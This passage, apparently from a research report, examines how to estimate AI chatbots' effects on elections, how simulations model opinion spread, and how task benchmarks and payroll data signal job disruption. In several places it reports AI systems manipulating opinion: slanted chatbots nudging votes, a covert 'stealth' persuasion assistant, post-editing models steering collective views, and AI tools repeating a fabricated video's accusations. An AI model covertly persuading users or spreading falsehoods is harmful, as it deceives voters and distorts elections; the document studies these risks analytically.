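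Reach could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 40%, depending on what counts as contact. But the wider measures include weaker contact, such as reading a two-sentence summary, which is unlikely to have the effect of a nine-minute conversation. Multiplying the 40% by an effect measured in conversations would be a mistake. Many of the questions also leave little room for persuasion. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes an analysis by Jonathan Nagler of New York University in which political questions made up 5% to 18% of queries in datasets from Grok and ChatGPT. Users asked for facts, such as the date of the election, much more often than for judgments.

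The reach of chatbots is also growing. The share of American adults who get news from them at least sometimes rose from 9% in 2025 to 15% in August 2026, though 65% never do (Haner 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots Has Ticked Up*).

### What election campaigns usually achieve

Political scientists measured persuasion in elections long before chatbots existed, and they mostly found very small effects. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 ads from the 2016 US presidential campaign. Across 59 experiments, they randomly assigned 34,000 people to watch campaign ads or a car insurance ad. On average, a campaign ad moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about −0.7 to 2.1, so the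 true effect could be zero.

If the effect in the worked example is 0.7 points instead of three, the 6,000 votes fall to 1,400. The ads also worked about equally well on Democrats, Republicans and independents, which makes it less likely that a large group was easily persuaded despite the small average. Coppock and colleagues point out that if journals had published only the statistically significant results on favourability, readers would have seen just four, including effects nearly ten times the average. Early research on AI persuasion may overstate effects for the same reason.

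People in those experiments had to watch the ads. Field experiments avoid this by comparing voters whom a real campaign contacts with similar voters it does not contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 existing field experiments and reports nine new ones. The average effect on candidate choice was zero in both sets. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) found that ads with more than 1.1 million impressions had little effect on the Democratic share of the vote where they ran.

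An average effect of zero still allows for exceptions. Working America, a labour organisation that sends canvassers to people's doors, used early experiments to find out which voters were persuadable. Kalla and Broockman report that in one state this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than the organisation's usual targeting. If AI made such experiments cheap enough for every campaign to run, that might matter more than better messages would.

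The zero found in field experiments is the average effect of one more contact on voters who already know a lot about the candidates and hear from both parties. It doesn't show what would happen if one party stopped campaigning. The experiments also tested messages that campaigns sent to voters unprompted. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice has chosen to listen, so the result may not apply to them.

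### How long the effect lasts

The 40% in the worked example is close to what several studies found after about a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month among their British participants. In the first of two experiments in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state rate of college tuition rose by about 13 points after a conversation, and about 5 points of this remained five weeks later. On an index combining three immigration questions, 57% of the effect remained, so the figure depends on the measure even within one experiment.

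Other results were lower. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI's safety report on that model, puts the effect of AI conversations on hypothetical party preferences at 0.8% a week later. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 14% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect. In a separate trial on charitable donations, neither AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on how people responded to a new request about four and a half months later.

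Kalla and Broockman found that contact with voters tended to work only long before election day, and that the effect then faded. People seem harder to persuade closer to the vote, so waiting until the last week to avoid this decay probably wouldn't help a campaign much.

### When both sides use the same tools

Most trials test one persuader with no opponent. In an election the other party can buy the same model, so only the difference between the two campaigns' effects changes the margin. The rows below use the invented electorate of 10 million, keep persistence at 40% and rest on the assumption that the net effect is one campaign's effect minus the other's.

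| Situation | Net votes switched | Change in margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One side reaches 5% | 6,000 | 0.12 |
| One side reaches 60% | 72,000 | 1.44 |
| One side reaches 60%, the other 55% | 6,000 | 0.12 |
| Both reach 60%, with effects of 3 and 2.5 points | 12,000 | 0.24 |
| Both reach 60%, with equal effects | 0 | 0 |

Supporters of both American parties are already studying what language models say about candidates. According to Xinhua, the left-wing group Run for Something has a platform that tracks what the models say and recommends ways to change it, and the Center for Campaign Innovation, on the right, has researched the same question. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, counted 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million before the 2026 midterms, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. These figures show that campaigns adopted the technology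 quickly, but they don't measure whether it won votes.

Equal access to AI doesn't cancel out every persuasive effect. If a popular chatbot favours one candidate because of how its developer trained it, the other candidate can't buy an equal bias in the opposite direction. Voters may also adapt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that people who know AI can argue well for anything could become more stubborn against all arguments, including good ones. The effects measured today would then shrink, but public debate would get worse.

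### The price of a persuaded voter

A campaign with a fixed budget mainly wants to know what each vote costs. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates $48 to $74 per vote with a chatbot and $100 with video ads. The chatbot estimates divide the cost of getting one person to talk by the five-percentage-point effect that remained after about a month. When social media ads brought people in without paying them to take part, each conversation cost $3.68, which gives $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74 per vote.

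For the ads, the researchers asked 12 academics and campaign professionals what share of an effect measured in a survey would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, which reduces an effect of five points to 0.05 points. At $50 per thousand viewings, each persuaded voter then costs $100.

This comparison depends almost entirely on that choice. At the experts' median of 14%, the ads would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. The researchers also assumed that the chatbot keeps its full survey effect outside the survey, although they found that people recruited through social media were less willing to engage with it than paid survey participants were. If the chatbot also kept only 14% of its effect, its cost would rise to between about $340 and $530 per persuaded voter. The study therefore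 gives little reason to think that chatbots are cheaper. A "vote" here means a change of opinion on a policy such as college tuition, which may not change anyone's choice of candidate.

Its findings about scale are more robust. The site that supplied the cheapest conversations has about 110,000 active American users, who would yield 5,500 votes if they all took part. Showing the paid social media ad to 130 million adults would produce an estimated 57,000 votes. At the same response rate, showing it to every voter in an electorate of 10 million would switch about 4,400 votes. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people, but would yield only 21,000 votes at the pessimistic rate of 1%.

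### Small risks shared by many people

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose argued in the 1980s that a small risk shared by many people can cause more cases than a large risk borne by a few. Many heart attacks, for instance, happen to people with unremarkable cholesterol levels, because there are so many of them. Looking for harm from AI only among the most vulnerable people, such as those who talk to a chatbot for hours a day, can therefore miss most of it. Rose also noted that a measure that greatly benefits a population may offer very little to each person who takes part, which he called the prevention paradox.

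Suppose that 100,000 heavy users of a slanted chatbot each have a 5% chance of changing their vote, while the other 9.9 million voters each have a 0.1% chance (again, invented numbers). The heavy users account for 5,000 switched votes and everyone else for 9,900. Protecting every heavy user would still leave about two thirds of the switches. Halving the risk for everyone else would prevent almost as many switches, although hardly anyone would notice the difference.

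Small effects are hard to detect in testing before release. A simple trial would need almost four million people in each group to reliably detect a change of 0.1 percentage points in a candidate's support. A developer could therefore find no effect in a large, careful study and still release a model that switches thousands of votes.

Unlike heart attacks, votes can cancel out. If half of the 9,900 switch in each direction, the result stays the same. Rose's argument therefore applies best to a slant that pushes most people the same way.

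### The sceptical case

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that people have overestimated the influence of generative AI on elections. Many commentators predicted outsized effects in 2024, but these did not happen, and traditional sources of influence mattered much more. A 2024 article in Government Technology gives some of the reasons. People usually update their beliefs slightly when they see new information, but this rarely changes what they do. So many things shape a national vote that any one message can have only a small effect.

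These reasons don't depend on how well a model writes, so they could still hold as models improve. The sceptics' case is weaker on how many people AI reaches, because far fewer people consulted chatbots in 2024, and failed predictions about fake videos are weak evidence about assistants that voters choose to ask. The 2026 midterms might offer a better test. Bode and Groome published their account of AI in those elections about two weeks after the vote, but it draws on a meeting of researchers held a few days before the vote, so the research it describes covers how people used AI and how accurate the answers were.

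The simplest reply to the sceptics is that a small effect can decide an extremely close election. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of nearly six million in 2000, so 269 people switching would have reversed the result. Coppock makes the same point about ads in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), a Yale press release. But the weather could also have decided a contest that close, and nobody knows in advance which contests will be.

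It is more useful to ask how often a given shift would change the winner. If margins are equally likely to fall anywhere between a ten-point loss and a ten-point win, a shift of 0.12 points changes the result 0.6% of the time, and a shift of 1.44 points about 7% of the time. A slant in a widely used chatbot could affect many contests at once. Across 100 contests like these, a 0.12-point shift has about a 45% chance of changing at least one result.

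### Effects that the formula leaves out

The formula counts everyone as one vote, but some people have much more influence. A foreign government that wants a change in trade policy may get further by persuading a few dozen legislators and their advisers than by persuading a million voters. Officials use AI assistants too, so reaching them would no longer be the main obstacle. But they have firmer views than most people and staff who can check what they read, so trials on paid volunteers are a poor guide to how they would respond.

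AI could also change what an election is about without changing anyone's opinion of the issues. On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee, James Talarico, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026). Even voters who don't believe such a story may spend the last two weeks of the campaign hearing about it instead of about schools or taxes. Measuring this effect would require data on what people discussed as well as whom they preferred.

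AI could also affect an election result by changing turnout. Keeping a supporter at home moves the margin by one vote, while converting them moves it by two, but keeping them at home may be easier. In the AP-NORC poll, 12% of adults had used or planned to use AI to find out how to vote. Bode and Groome describe an audit by Kevin Greene of Princeton in which about 92% to 95% of most chatbots' answers about voting logistics were accurate. At those rates, if each adult in that 12% asked one question, between six and ten of every thousand adults would get a wrong answer. AI could also raise turnout, since the British petition experiment suggests that chatbots may be better at mobilising supporters than at converting opponents.

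The hardest possibility to rule out is a slow drift in one direction. Suppose a slanted assistant shifts opinion by 0.1 points every month. If 40% of the accumulated change carries over from each month to the next, the total levels off at about 0.17 points, however long this continues. If 95% carries over, it levels off at two points. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether the effect of persuasion keeps fading or is partly permanent.

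In the experiments with debaters, 14% of the AI's effect lasted at least five months, whereas a steady loss of 60% a month would have left only 1%. The comparison is rough, because the 60% figure comes from different experiments, in which about 40% of the effect remained after a month. Still, it suggests that fading slows down and that a small part of the change may last. However, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* found that its covert assistant had barely changed users' views by the end of the study. Eight weeks is too short to reveal a drift that takes years, and over several years researchers would struggle to find a comparison group that hadn't used AI.

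## Simulating how influence spreads through a population

Multiplying reach by effect ignores the influence voters have on one another. Someone persuaded by a chatbot may pass the argument on to a sister or a colleague, or friends may talk them out of it. Suppose a chatbot persuades 1,000 people directly, and each of them persuades 0.2 others on average, who do the same in turn (these numbers are invented). The total is 1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 1,250 people. If each person persuades 0.8 others, the total is 5,000, and at 0.9 it is 10,000. A modest error in estimating how much people influence one another can therefore change the total more than a large error in the chatbot's measured effect.

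Even this sum assumes that everyone has similar friends and that there are always new people to persuade. An agent-based model drops those assumptions. It simulates many individual agents (here, simulated people, not AI systems) who follow rules, and population patterns emerge from their interactions. In early 2025, Swarup proposed using such models to study harms from generative AI and knew of none that did so. A few have appeared since.

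### An agent-based model, step by step

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, modelled a feature that LinkedIn offered for more than two years, in which a language model improves a user's post before it goes out. The AI doesn't argue with anyone. It only rewrites what people were already going to say. The model has five parts:

1. **Agents.** Each simulated person has an opinion between 0 (against) and 1 (in favour), and a level of stubbornness, *s*, which is the weight they keep giving to their original opinion.
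2. **Network.** This records who influences whom. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a real piece of Twitter with about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections.
3. **Update rule.** At each step, everyone recalculates their opinion: new opinion = *s* × original opinion + (1 − *s*) × average opinion that their contacts appear to hold.
4. **AI intervention.** Some users have the AI edit their posts, so their followers see the edited opinion instead of the real one.
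5. **Outcome measure.** The researchers compare the average opinion after 100 steps with the average in a run without AI.

The researchers based the size of the AI's push on an experiment. They had language models rewrite human-written posts on contested topics, told the models to preserve the meaning, and scored the posts' stance before and after. Google's Gemma 3 12B, which they used in the simulation, pushed posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism.

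In a simplified version, everyone is equally stubborn, friends influence each other equally, and the AI moves every post a fraction *a* of the way towards a fixed point. The final shift in average opinion is then:

shift = (1 − *s*) ÷ (*s* + *a*(1 − *s*)) × average change the AI makes to a post

Suppose, with invented numbers, that average opinion starts at 0.5 and the AI edits each post to move it a tenth of the way towards 0.8. One round of editing raises the average post by 0.03.

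| Stubbornness | Final shift in average opinion | Compared with a single edit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.142 | 4.7 times as large |
| 0.3 | 0.057 | 1.9 times as large |
| 0.6 | 0.019 | 0.6 times as large |

The network amplifies the bias if people are easily swayed and dampens it if they are stubborn. With these numbers, the switch happens at a stubbornness of about 0.47.

In the full simulation, with 60% of users letting the AI edit their posts, the shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. This was the largest result across a range of settings, and a ratio can be large even if the shift is small. The simulation used real Twitter connections, but the researchers chose the users' stubbornness and starting opinions. The result shows that amplification is possible and gives a reason to measure how stubborn people are.

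The outcome measure matters too. As *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) points out, a population can move towards one position and become more uniform at the same time, and an average captures only the movement. For an election, the share of people on each side of 0.5 may be more useful than an average or a measure of uniformity.

### How tolerance can decide the result

In the Twitter model, people listen to all their contacts, however much they disagree. Bounded-confidence models, which two research groups proposed independently in the early 2000s, instead assume that people adjust only to opinions close enough to their own. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* (2026) uses this rule to update beliefs.

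Suppose two people hold opinions of 0.4 and 0.6, and each moves a quarter of the way toward the other when they talk. If both tolerate differences of up to 0.3, the gap of 0.2 is small enough that each moves by 0.05, to 0.45 and 0.55. After enough conversations they will almost agree. If they tolerate differences of only 0.15, they won't move, however often they talk. Only the tolerance differs between the two cases, so whether the two people converge depends on a parameter that nobody has measured.

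If we add a chatbot that always expresses an opinion of 0.5 and keep the tolerance at 0.15, both people are close enough to listen to it. Each conversation moves them a quarter of the way towards the chatbot's opinion, so after two conversations they are at about 0.44 and 0.56. They are now close enough to influence each other. But if the chatbot's opinion is 0.3, only the first person listens, and the two drift further apart. An experiment that measured the chatbot's effect on each person separately would miss this change in who listens to whom.

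Rodrigo (2025), in *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles*, simulated the opinions of 500 people with access to an "Oracle", an AI that reports the community's average opinion. If everyone gave the Oracle some weight whatever it said, all opinions converged, even when that weight was only 1%. If people listened only when the Oracle already roughly agreed with them, separate camps usually survived. A forecast of whether a popular chatbot will unite or divide people therefore depends on whether they listen to answers they disagree with. Experiments could measure this, but the results would probably vary between people and topics.

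### Populations made from language models

Rules like these leave out most of what happens in a conversation. Since 2023 many researchers have replaced the rules with language models, which read messages and reply in character. A typical simulation works like this:

1. **Profile.** Researchers write a description of each person from census categories, survey answers or an interview.
2. **Prompt.** They instruct a language model to respond as that person would.
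3. **Memory.** The software stores what has happened to the agent and adds relevant parts to later prompts.
4. **Interaction.** Agents post, reply or talk to one another, often through an imitation of a social media feed.
5. **Aggregation.** Researchers survey the agents and add up the answers, as they would with real people.

Each step involves choices. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026), for example, agents have limited memories, their prompts don't presuppose an outcome, and nobody tells them they are in an experiment.

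*Generative Agents* (2023), which made the approach popular, put 25 agents in a small virtual town. The researchers had 100 people compare how believable the agents' answers to interview questions were. Believable behaviour can still be inaccurate, so later work compared agents with particular people.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used an AI interviewer to talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a language model and had it answer survey questions as that person. They originally reported, as *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) summarises, that the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own two weeks later.

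That isn't the same as getting 85% of answers right. In a later version of the study, which used Claude Opus 5.5, people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time.

| Method | Answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Agent with demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
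| Agent with the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |

An agent given only someone's age, race, politics and similar facts predicts their answers barely better than guessing the most common answer. Adding interviews makes the agent much more accurate. But a conventional statistical method, trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, reached 72.6% accuracy without a language model.

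### Good rankings, wrong sizes

Park and colleagues also ran five published experiments on both the participants and their simulated versions, and these results matter more for estimating persuasion. The agents with interviews and survey answers were good at predicting which experiments would have larger effects, with a correlation of 0.92, though this is based on only five experiments. They typically overestimated the size of the effects by a factor of 4.9, and agents with only demographic facts by a factor of 8.2. In one experiment the real effect was close to zero, but the demographic agents showed a clear, statistically significant effect. This is a serious problem for studying diffuse harms, where the question is often whether a small effect exists.

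Simulated people also vary too little. The spread of the demographic agents' answers was 70% of the real spread, compared with 87% for agents built from interviews and survey answers. The demographic agents' attitudes also matched their political ideology too closely, with an average correlation of 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the real people. In a bounded-confidence process, too little variety would mean more people had opinions close enough to influence one another, so a simulated population might reach agreement that a real one wouldn't.

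Some newer work predicts the opinions of groups instead of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) presents a system that needs no interviews and runs on a laptop. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. On questions held back from training, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution. Using the national result for every group would give an error of 5.6%, so the system improves on this very crude method by about one percentage point. These tests measure how well the system reproduces existing opinions, not how those opinions would change after contact with a chatbot.

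Other papers have focused on scale. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a run with 19,235 agents over 15 steps, which took about 275,000 calls to a language model, and *S²-MAS* (2026) offers 500 million personas. Adding agents reduces random error, but if they all run on the same model and share its bias, the bias remains. *SocioVerse2* cautions that claims about real causal effects need outside validation.

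### The case against these simulations

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed 35 studies in which language-model agents interact. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as whether the behaviour looked plausible to the researchers or to paid raters. Some used a language model as the judge. Most drew conclusions from a single run, although the same prompt can produce different answers each time.

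Larooij and Törnberg judge a simulation by whether it is accurate enough for its intended purpose. Many studies fail this test because they check the wrong thing. Showing that agents write like Twitter users, for example, does little to validate a simulation of how a recommendation algorithm affects sharing. Reproducing a well-known pattern, such as echo chambers, isn't strong evidence either, because the model's training data probably includes descriptions of it. One of the reviewed studies compared agents directly with people and found that the agents showed more herd behavior. A simulation with that flaw would exaggerate how much influence spreads between people.

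Cost is one reason for the lack of repeated runs. Larooij and Törnberg estimate that a small simulation with 100 agents cost $5 on OpenAI's cheapest model in mid-2025 and $100 on a better one. Testing ten values for each of two parameters, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 on the cheapest model and $100,000 on the better one (their figure of half a million appears to be an arithmetic error). Prices have changed since, but each additional parameter still multiplies the number of runs.

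Even repeated runs of the same design wouldn't be enough, because results can depend on details such as how the prompt is formatted. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of agents play a ten-round game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They described the players' personality either in a paragraph or in a bulleted list with the same meaning. With GPT-5.2, the list reduced cooperation by 76 percentage points. The gap between formats was about 77 points with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek V3.2, so testing only DeepSeek would have missed the effect.

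Ye and colleagues also simulated a social network of 100 agents. Doubling the number of posts that agents saw made like-minded agents interact more with one another, while changing how much the agents remembered made no significant difference. Some design choices therefore affect the results more than others, and it is hard to guess in advance which ones will.

Ye and colleagues accept that all research methods, including surveys and simple agent-based models, are sensitive to such choices, but point out that other fields have developed standard checks for this. Simple models also have the advantage, emphasised by Larooij and Törnberg, that anyone can see why they behave as they do. It is obvious why the two people at 0.4 and 0.6 don't move, but if two language-model agents don't move, the cause could be the persona, the prompt, the training or chance.

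Larooij and Törnberg go further and say these simulations currently seem to contribute neither theory nor empirical findings. That is too harsh for work like that of Park and colleagues, which carefully tests agents against real people, but the review excluded that work because its agents don't interact. The best-validated simulations therefore don't model social spread, and many of those that do have little validation.

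### Language models in the role of the audience

Simulating AI persuasion with language models is also circular, because the same kind of system plays both the persuader and the audience. If both were trained on similar text, the simulated audience may respond too strongly to the kinds of arguments models tend to write. Larooij and Törnberg cite evidence that models favour their own output when judging text, and a simulated voter performs a similar task when it assesses a chatbot's argument.

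Simulations can also understate how far false beliefs spread. *LLM-Agent-based Social Simulation for Attitude Diffusion* describes work by Chuang and colleagues in which agents had a strong bias towards accurate information and drifted towards consensus whatever their persona. A simulated conspiracy theorist may therefore give up the theory too easily, and a false rumour that would spread among people may die out among agents.

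*Competing Influence in LLM Populations* raises a related difficulty. A simulated population may move towards one side because of persuasion, or because the underlying model already leaned that way. Researchers can run the simulation without the persuader and subtract the drift that still occurs, but this works only if the drift doesn't also change how agents respond to arguments. Using one company's model as the persuader and another's as the audience probably helps less than it seems to, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families had largely similar opinions and biases, perhaps because their training data overlaps.

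Some research avoids the problem by studying AI agents for their own sake. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) measures how one agent's influence spreads among other agents. Its results are useful to anyone who runs a network of AI agents but are poor evidence about voters.

Even a simulation that matched all past experiments might make wrong predictions about a new model. Tests before release are meant to catch persuasive abilities that earlier models lacked, and neither the training data nor past experiments can show how people respond to those abilities.

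### Forecasts, mechanisms and field studies

To base a release decision on a simulation, a developer would need to forecast how far its AI model would shift opinion across a population. Current simulations aren't accurate enough for this. The shifts that could matter in an election may be around one percentage point or less, while the European simulation misplaces about 4.5% of answers even before any attempt at persuasion. Some of that error would cancel out in a comparison of runs with and without the AI, but it is unclear how much. People also adapt. Swarup gives the example of stock traders, who exploit any regular pattern until it disappears, and rival campaigns might likewise erase a predicted advantage. Ye and colleagues want the strictest checks for simulations that inform policy, and simulations used for release decisions belong in that category.

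Simulations are much better used to compare mechanisms. Rodrigo expected that if everyone had some access to the truth, adding the Oracle would help the community agree on it sooner. In his simulations, the Oracle could delay agreement instead, plausibly because it averaged in everyone's early mistakes. This result raises a possibility that researchers might not have thought to test, though it doesn't show that chatbots slow down learning.

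Simulations can also show which unknowns matter most. In the worked example with AI-edited posts, lowering people's stubbornness from 0.6 to 0.1 made the final shift more than seven times as large. A developer with money for one more study might learn more by measuring how much people yield to their friends than by measuring the AI's bias more precisely.

The next step would be an experiment with real people in a network. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes a controlled setting in which people and AI agents share a network. In preliminary results, the mixed networks ended up less polarised than the others. A simulation could help researchers choose which networks to test and how long to run them, but it would be a poor way to decide how many participants to recruit. The sample size a trial needs is proportional to the inverse square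 of the effect size, so a researcher who relied on a simulated effect 4.9 times too large would recruit only about a twenty-fourth of the people required.

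## Task performance as an early sign of economic disruption

Economic disruption looks easier to test for than persuasion, because a developer can give a model real work before release and see how well it does. But a model that can draft an insurer's letters has not yet cost anyone a job. The path from one to the other has six steps:

1. **Capability:** the model can do the task at least some of the time.
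2. **Reliability:** it succeeds often enough, and people can catch its mistakes cheaply enough, that using it saves time.
3. **Adoption:** firms use it for that task.
4. **Reorganisation:** they rearrange the remaining work so that it takes fewer hours of people's time.
5. **Demand:** customers don't buy so much more that firms need those hours after all.
6. **Employment:** firms employ fewer people, instead of cutting hours or pay.

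Most tests measure only capability, and a few also measure reliability. The other steps depend on firms and their customers.

### From tasks to jobs

Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill 80% of the hours in a job, and checking its work takes people a quarter of the time those tasks used to take. (All the numbers under this heading are invented, except the survey results.) Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 40, with 20 for the tasks AI can't do and 20 for checking. Each worker therefore produces 2.5 times as much as before. If customers want twice as much as before, employment falls by 20%, because 2 ÷ 2.5 is 0.8. If they want three times as much, it rises by 20%.

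This assumes that AI's work always passes the check. A more general version is:

employment compared with before = demand × [(1 − a) + a × (c + f)]

Here *a* is the share of hours AI takes on, *c* is checking time as a share of the task's original time, and *f* is the share of AI's work that people must redo. Demand is 1 if customers want the same amount as before.

| Demand | AI's work always passes | People redo a quarter of it |
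|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | −60% | −40% |
| Doubles | −20% | +20% |
| Triples | +20% | +80% |

If demand doubles, the failure rate alone determines whether the job grows or shrinks. The size of the change also depends on adoption. If the firms that use AI account for half of output, the 60% fall in the first row becomes 30%.

Demand is the hardest part to predict. If wages are a firm's only cost and it uses all its savings to lower its price, the price falls by 60% when AI's work always passes. Employment then stays level only if people buy 2.5 times as much, which means they spend the same total as before. People might buy that much more software, but an insurer's customers don't want 2.5 times as many claims letters.

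Firms may also keep the savings instead of cutting prices. Genre and Parpais (2026) surveyed French firms with at least 20 employees for the Banque de France. The firms expected productivity gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, but no significant fall in their selling prices. Without lower prices, customers have less reason to buy more. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), the French Treasury (DG Trésor) also describes replacement and higher labour demand as opposing forces, and concludes that empirical studies can't yet determine the total effect.

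### Exposure scores

The best-known attempt to rate the whole economy is *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), which used O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation. For each task, human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes a person, with no loss of quality. In the most widely used version of the score, a task counts fully if the model alone could do this and half if it would also need extra software. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four that count fully and two that count half, would score 0.5.

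The exposure score doesn't indicate whether the number of jobs will rise or fall, though the word "exposure" sounds like a warning. Halving the time a task takes can lead to either outcome, as the arithmetic shows. The raters also judged what was technically possible, not what firms would pay for, and they did so when GPT-4 was new.

### Tests on professional work

Later tests had models do the work. For GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025, models produced reports, spreadsheets and other typical work from 44 occupations. Professionals compared each result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model matched or beat the expert nearly half the time. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, gave AI agents whole freelance projects that clients had paid for. In its first results, published weeks later, the best agent produced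 acceptable work on 2.5% of projects.

Models have improved greatly since then, so neither figure describes what AI can do now. But the gap shows that a score depends heavily on how much of the job the test includes. GDPval supplied clear instructions and the necessary files, whereas a freelance project can fail because a single file doesn't open or two drawings conflict.

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons why benchmark scores have risen faster than AI's economic impact. Benchmark designers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of by human performance, they favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch AI, their research organisation, therefore tried models on its own regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context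 and use tools, and staff graded them by the standards they apply to people. In October 2026, the highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on six models, including the successors to both. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Anyone relying on the index would have expected them to be equally useful to Epoch. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Epoch is a single, unusual workplace, so these scores are a poor guide to how well a model would do other work, such as handling insurance claims.

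A benchmark's value as an early warning also depends on which occupations it covers. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. This makes sense for tracking the most capable models, but GDPval's approach is better for warning of disruption to jobs, because millions of people do routine office work and a cheaper model may be enough to replace some of it. Kan and colleagues are right that cost limits adoption, since many tasks aren't worth the price of a top model.

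### Time horizons and the cost of checking

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In November 2026 METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

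A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, so using it doesn't save the full 27 hours. Suppose checking its attempt takes 3 hours and a failed attempt is useless. On average, a person then spends 3 hours checking and 13.5 hours redoing failed work. The total is 16.5 hours, a saving of 39%. If checking takes 14 hours, the total is 27.5 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the model. In general, the model saves time only if checking time, as a fraction of the time the task takes a person, is less than the model's success rate.

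METR's tasks are mostly in software and have answers that are easy to check. In many other jobs, checking takes a lot of work. A lawyer, for example, may have to repeat much of the research behind a legal memo to find out whether it missed an important case. A model with the same time horizon in both fields could therefore save a programmer far more time than a lawyer.

### What people use AI for

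Usage data can show whether people have adopted AI for a task. The Anthropic Economic Index matches conversations with Claude to the tasks in O*NET and estimates what share of use relates to each occupation. It also separates use that automates a task from use that assists a person, such as giving feedback on a draft. But the index covers only one company's models, and its March 2025 release included only the consumer app. Counting conversations also doesn't measure how many hours people saved.

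Surveys of firms cover all AI products but give less detail about tasks. Genre and Parpais found that two thirds of the French firms they surveyed used generative AI in early 2026, mainly in support functions. The share was above 80% among firms with at least 500 employees. Only 31% of the firms that used it had seen productivity gains, or about a fifth of all the firms surveyed. So even where adoption is widespread, most firms may not yet need fewer people.

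### Young workers in the United States

The most detailed evidence on outcomes comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used data from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. They divided occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' scores and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

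They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment rose by about 6% overall, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, so young people's employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other occupations. The same calculation gave a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

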